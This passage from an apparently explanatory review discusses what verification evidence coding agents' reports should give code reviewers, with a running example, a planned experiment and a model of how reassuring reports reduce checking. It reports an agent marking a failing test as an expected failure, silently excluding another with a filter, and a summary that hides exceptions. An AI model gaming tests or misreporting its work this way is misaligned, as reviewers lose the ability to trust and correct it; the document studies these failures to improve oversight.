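If reviewers read only a little of a report, it has to contain the facts they need most. Estes and colleagues started with seven kinds of information that reviewers of human-written code ask for, which earlier researchers had derived from 900 review discussions. They added four that matter more when an agent writes the change, including evidence of verification. They then worked out which of the eleven the record of an agent's session could provide.

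For verification, they ask which checks ran after the last edit, what each one ran, who wrote it, how it ended, and whether the agent modified a check between runs. They also ask whether the agent saw a failure before it first edited anything, which helps to show that the change was needed. The answers for the running example would be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What failed before the first edit? | A, B, C, D and E, in run 1 |
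| Which checks ran after the last edit? | Runs 2 and 3, both with the project's tests |
| How did they end? | E failed in run 2; nothing failed in run 3 |
| Who wrote the tests? | The project's developers |
| Did the agent modify a check between runs? | Yes, it marked C as an expected failure after run 1 |

The second question reveals E's failure because it covers every check since the last edit, not only the final one. The question about authorship lets a reviewer give less weight to tests that the agent wrote for its own code. The last question reveals the mark on C.

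None of the questions directly reveals the omission of test D, which the agent excluded with a filter without modifying the test itself. A reader could find the filter in the command but would have to know what it removed. A report based on these questions would therefore still need the full-suite count and the list of exclusions.

Estes's team proposes that software should extract the answers from the session record and cite the step behind each one. The software would label the agent's own reasoning as an explanation, to separate it from what the tools recorded. The team illustrates this with one real session but hasn't yet reported how accurate the extraction is. The team also considers a session record only a partial answer to the question of verification. The reviewer still has to judge whether a test recorded as passing exercised the changed code.

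None of the human studies described here gives reviewers the same code change with different forms of test report, so there is no direct measure of how much any of these formats helps. Estes and colleagues plan an experiment close to this, in which reviewers of real agent pull requests will see the diff alone, the raw session record or the extracted evidence. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve an incorrect change, but will also record comprehension, review time and whether reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy. They will then repeat the experiment with model reviewers.

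This comparison would measure both what reviewers understand and what they decide, using their observed behaviour. But it would test all the extracted evidence at once. If reviewers did better with it, the result wouldn't show whether the cause was the run history, the information about who wrote the tests, or having less to read. Justifying a long form would require a further comparison that adds one field at a time.

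### Length and false assurance

People may not read a 12-row report with attachments, but its thorough appearance may still reassure them.

Some evidence supports the first. One of Wu's participants didn't check the final sheet because it was long, and another admitted not reading every comment. Kumar's developers skipped most written explanations. Models don't necessarily benefit from more material either. Guo's team gave its six reviewers the agent's entire session record, and this didn't produce the best balance between catching defects and accepting good patches for any of them. With the full record, one model caught only 17% of the omissions.

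For the second objection, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a small experiment and a model. In the experiment, an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted financial briefs that each contained nine figures. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment tested one model working from explicit costs, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

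Lijo's mathematical model helps to explain why a report can do harm as well as good. Suppose a piece of work is defective with probability *q*. Finding a defect that is there takes *κ* minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. If the chance of not yet having found the defect falls exponentially with time, checking is worthwhile only when *q* is above a threshold:

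*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†), and defects then slip through at the rate *q*†. In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%.

Suppose one in ten agent changes is defective. A good report could halve the time a reviewer takes to find a problem, for instance by linking each claim to the relevant line of output. But a reassuring report could make the reviewer believe that only one in a hundred changes is defective.

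| Effect of the report | Minutes spent checking | Defects that slip through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| Halves the time needed to find a defect | 7.9 | 0.42% |
| Makes the reviewer ten times too confident | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| Does both | 2.1 | 4.2% |

The last row is worrying because the report makes checking twice as easy but leaves the reviewer far too confident, and five times as many defects get through as with no report. The inputs are invented, and real reviewers don't calculate their checking time. But the direction of the effect is plausible, which is a reason to keep general reassurance out of even a well-organised report.

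The usual reply to both objections is to put a short summary above an attachment that anyone can check. Rahman's team similarly suggests a concise summary of tests and authorship for routine changes and fuller evidence for risky ones, such as those involving security or moving data. The full report on the 420-test suite already opens with a summary that takes a few seconds to read.

A reader who stops there still learns that C, D and E are unresolved. The attachment is useful even if few people open it, because a program can compare it with the summary and the submitted code. A reviewer with doubts can also compare the sources, as Wu's more successful participants did.

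The reply works only if the summary contains the exceptions. An agent could write "379 of 420 tests passed, full details attached", which is just as short but leaves D in a file that most readers won't open. Software should therefore select the exceptions by a fixed rule, such as the one given earlier for failed runs. If the rule selects 40 tests, the summary should give that number and name the tests closest to the changed code. A list that long is a good reason for the reviewer to open the attachment.
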